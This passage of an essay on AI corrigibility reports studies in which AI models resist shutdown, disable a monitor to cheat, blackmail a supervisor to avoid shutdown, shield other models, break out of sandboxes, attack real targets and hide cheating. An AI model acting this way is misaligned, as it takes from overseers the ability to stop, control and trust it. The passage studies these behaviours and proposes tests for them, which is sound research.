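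Hudson's method rewards an agent as though it had refused a correction and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with its own goal would come too late to earn it anything. A version for successors penalizes creating incorrigible agents, but it needs a list of the actions that would create one.

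Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 percent of the time with the transformed goal. With the transformed goal they still cheated about nine times in ten, but people could still stop them because they rarely disabled the monitor.

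### Can staying correctable be a goal?

Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible system to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least to report the fault. Three hospital robots show why this matters for the definition:

| Robot | The wire to its stop button breaks | An operator presses a working button |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | Leaves it broken | Keeps going |
| Indifferent | Leaves it broken | Stops |
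| Maintaining | Repairs it or calls a technician | Stops |

The indifferent robot and the maintaining robot both accept correction, but only the maintaining robot has correctability as a goal. It keeps the stop command working despite disturbances such as a broken wire, and it can do so in more than one way. It would pass Powers's test because anyone who cut the wire would find the connection restored. The indifferent robot only has a limit on what it will overcome to deliver medicine.

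Like the sweating body in Nagel's scheme, the maintaining robot contains two goal-directed systems, one for delivering medicine and one for staying correctable. The delivery system does not overcome a stop command. To stay correctable, the robot has to overcome its own delivery in progress, and it compensates by stopping.

So persistence can support correction, but it can also cause problems. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behavior at all costs might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It might also refuse to let its operator go home because nobody else knows how to press the shutdown button. And if the operator orders the agent to remove the button, it must either disobey her or stop being correctable.

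The maintaining robot accepts a stop command in order to keep a goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), go further and count giving up a goal among the marks of purposive behavior. They describe a purposive act as having a beginning, a middle in which the agent compensates for disturbances or changes its method, and an ending. They call one possible ending *coherent abandonment*. In their example, a party guest looks for ginger ale in the refrigerator and the pantry, then gives up the goal of finding any in the house because he has a higher goal, and gets some at a café.

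By this standard, never giving up can count against having a purpose. A faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle forever is not pursuing anything, and neither are James's iron filings, which press against the card indefinitely. Stopping isn't enough to show purpose either. If the hospital robot freezes in a doorway when it receives a stop command, nothing in its behavior suggests it had a goal to abandon. If it hands the medicine to a nurse and parks out of the way, it has dropped the delivery in a way that makes sense given a higher goal, the patient's care.

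Barandiaran and Rama's account therefore conflicts with the idea that a purposive agent must keep its current goal, but it does not show that such an agent would let people change its highest goal. The guest gives up searching the house because he still wants the drink. Barandiaran and Rama put the agent's maintenance of its own organization at the top of their hierarchy, and a permanent shutdown would end that maintenance. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and reply that they are worried about the highest goal.

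### What the thesis has to add

The definition allows a system to keep itself correctable, so the thesis that correctability is anti-natural requires further premises. The argument from useful subgoals works only if the agent foresees the correction, judges it by its present goal and has no other goal that outweighs resisting. The argument from problem-solving works only if an agent that learns in training to get around obstacles will also get around an operator's commands, even though it can tell the two apart.

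Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to derive resistance to shutdown from the assumption that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its behavior in training. For every reward function that makes shutting down the better choice in a new situation, there are other equally likely ones that swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, these make staying on the better choice. Thorstad replies that trained systems do not treat all such possibilities alike. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

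His reply creates a difficulty for his own side, because an agent that carries its respect for requests into new situations will presumably carry its skill at getting around obstacles there too. The thesis requires competence to generalize widely while deference does not. The book's online resources give a reason to expect this. Training may instill only a brittle imitation of corrigibility that looks right on the training examples, while rewarding the AI for getting around obstacles every time it solves a hard problem.

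They also point out that mathematicians at several workshops failed to find a good solution to the button problem, though they add that the world has put far more effort into string theory. Failure at a few workshops is weak evidence that no solution exists. The mathematicians were also working on how to write down a corrigible goal, which is a different question from how widely deference generalizes. That depends on training, and researchers can measure it only in trained systems.

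## What do current AI systems do when people interfere?

Shah's argument and the anti-natural thesis both suggest that a model that persists against ordinary obstacles may also resist people who try to stop it. If so, the models best at finishing tasks should also be the hardest to interrupt, and developers should find it difficult to weaken either trait without weakening the other. If developers can train the two traits separately, a model could become both better at finishing tasks and easier to stop.

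### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown test. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen leading models request and solve math problems one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

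In this version, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. They had instructions to solve problems and a notice that something was about to interrupt them, which they could have treated as a fault in the setup. The rates therefore show strong persistence, but not what the models would do if someone clearly wanted them to stop.

Palisade then used the user's message to ask the models to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the message told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, the model still resisted 67 percent of the time. The rate fell to 2 percent only when the message said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

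Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter instructions. This is probably because Palisade also tried putting the instruction in the system prompt, where a developer writes a model's standing orders. If so, Grok 4 ignored the instruction even where an operator would naturally put it.

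Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its measure was stricter than Palisade's, because a model complied only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down. A model that first tried to save its answers failed. The team ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
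|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will then replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the task | 100% |

The clarified instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

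The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain these results better than a drive to survive. Gemini had two conflicting orders, and it was unclear which took priority. Its written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When Gemini had no advance warning, this idea appeared in 33 percent of the runs in which it failed to comply. Failures were much less common after a warning, but the idea appeared in 89 percent of them.

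This is a good argument against a survival drive, but it does not show that resistance is distinct from persistence. By the team's own account, Gemini resisted because it was still trying to finish the math problems. The last row of the table fits this explanation. Once the model has finished its task, a shutdown no longer blocks anything, so it is not a disturbance. An operator who interrupts a model halfway through a job has the same problem whether it resists in order to survive or only to finish the job.

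The two rows above the last are more encouraging, since a clear instruction alone stopped the model from treating shutdown as an obstacle. The team did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well when the team tried them. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 percent. The instruction also covers only shutdown, so the same model might still resist someone who cut its budget or took away a file it needed.

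### When no order conflicts with the shutdown

Conflicting orders do not explain every case. Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. In another version, Anthropic's researchers gave models no particular goal and told them that the replacement system would share their goals. Most of the models still turned to blackmail. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion that the scenario was staged.

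Later research at Google DeepMind also found that the wording of the prompts mattered. According to Fortune (2026), the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing when the prompts left out language stressing the importance of its goal. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

But Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language either, and her team saw models protect *other* models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model with which it had a friendly history. Persistence in an assigned task does not obviously explain this behavior. A model that lets people stop it may also not let them stop something else.

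Thorstad thinks the Palisade results provide little evidence about catastrophes, because the task was harmless, a single study supports only limited conclusions, and most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from one model out of thirteen. He is right about catastrophes, but the runs without an explicit instruction are also relevant to the link between ordinary persistence and resistance, and in those runs the three most capable models all resisted.

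### Limits that people set in advance

People also interfere with a system by deciding beforehand what it may use. Developers test whether a model respects such limits by giving it a task inside a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment, and counting how often it reaches outside to get the task done. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports Anthropic's results from a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened:

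| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, is more capable but crossed the boundary less than a twelfth as often. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it became better at finding security flaws while leaving its sandbox less often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Mythos 5.2 took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. It could hardly have finished that work if it gave up whenever something went wrong.

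Mythos 5.2 crossed boundaries less often than Mythos 5. If capability alone determined how often a model crosses them, it should have done so at least as often. The fall is good evidence against the idea that more capable models must resist more, whatever their developers do. It is weaker evidence against the anti-natural thesis, because Yudkowsky and Soares already expect good behavior in situations that resemble training, and a sandbox test may be one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees only tentatively with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is still low.

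Models can still cross boundaries. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes. Recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Mythos 5.2 crossed boundaries less often than Mythos 5 when it had not been told to.

Boundary crossings seem to be rare in ordinary use. For Mythos 5.1, the version between the two, Anthropic found them in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored. This figure is not comparable with the 3.1 percent, because every sandbox scenario gave the model an opportunity to cross a boundary, which most everyday requests do not. In the crossings Anthropic found, the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal, much as DeepMind had concluded about Gemini.

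In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

One possible excuse is that the model thought the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, tested this in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Cheating also occurs across companies. *Every frontier AI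 model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

In four other incidents, Claude models gained access to real outside systems, and a false belief may explain more of what they did. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The incidents are worrying evidence that models sometimes go past limits to finish a task. But nobody affected by them or by AISI's exercise was trying to stop a model, so they do not show how a model responds to a person who tells it to stop.

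### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects it is being tested might behave well during the test but differently elsewhere. AISI found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and could mention the possibility and then act as it would anywhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Another AI model used evidence about the tested model's internal state to judge whether the tested model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It judged that this happened in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for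 Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed or by how much.

Without that information, the 3.1 percent is hard to interpret, because very different behavior could produce the same overall rate. Suppose Mythos 5.2 had suspected a test in 96 percent of the sandbox scenarios and never crossed the boundary in those. (The 96 percent comes from a different test, so this is only an illustration.) It would then have crossed in about 78 percent of the remaining scenarios (3.1 ÷ 4). If suspicion made no difference, it would have crossed in 3.1 percent of scenarios whether or not it suspected a test.

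The low rate in ordinary use makes the first case less likely, since a model that usually crossed boundaries when it judged itself unobserved should be caught more often. But Anthropic measured that rate on Mythos 5.1, and nobody knows how many of the monitored tasks gave the model a reason to cross a boundary.

Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. Gemini seems to have resisted shutdown partly because it mistook the notice for a puzzle, and Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify its attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Both explanations could be partly true.

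Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. This is sensible, because a model can mistake a real situation for a simulated one. But the same reasoning does not apply to good behavior, which a model might show only because it suspects a test.

### Matching the obstacles

None of these studies compares how the same model responds to an accident and to interference by a person. Palisade's test includes a shutdown but no equivalent fault, and Anthropic's sandbox has a boundary that people set but none that arose by chance. Menon and colleagues' stock-trading test compared pressure from outsiders with a change in the model's instructions, but neither prevented the model from working.

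A better experiment would use the same agent, task and obstacle each time and change only where the obstacle came from. Suppose an agent is copying a company's records to a new database when it loses its main connection to the old one, but it could finish over a slower backup connection. In the first version, a hardware fault has cut the main connection. In the second, the administrator has cut it and left a message telling the agent to stop copying. In the third, someone with no authority over the work has done both. The agent's instructions would state whose orders count, which would avoid the ambiguity that DeepMind found.

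The researchers would then count how often the agent used the backup connection to finish. Three agents might produce these invented results:

| Agent | Hardware fault | Administrator | Unauthorized person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Selective | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| Easily discouraged | 10% | 2% | 10% |

If a test included only the administrator, the selective agent and the easily discouraged one would both look safe. But only the selective agent would show that developers can remove persistence against authorized people while keeping it against faults. The third version checks whether the agent responds to the administrator's authority or to any message that says stop. A careful agent might ask the administrator before using the backup, so the researchers should count that response separately.

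To find out whether one kind of persistence causes the other, researchers could take an agent that uses the backup after half of all faults and train it further on faults alone. Suppose it then used the backup after 90 percent of faults. If its use of the backup after the administrator's orders also rose, from 2 percent to 30, then training it to persist after faults would have made it persist more often after orders too. If that figure stayed at 2 percent, the training would not have had this effect, at least for orders as clear as these. Researchers could also train another agent only to obey the administrator and see whether it began to give up after faults.

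The agent should have as little reason as possible to suspect a test. The researchers could take the faults from records of real work and have administrators give genuine stop orders during such work. They would also have to check that the agent suspected a test about equally often in each version. If the administrator's message made the agent more suspicious than the hardware fault did, it might stop only because it thought someone was watching.
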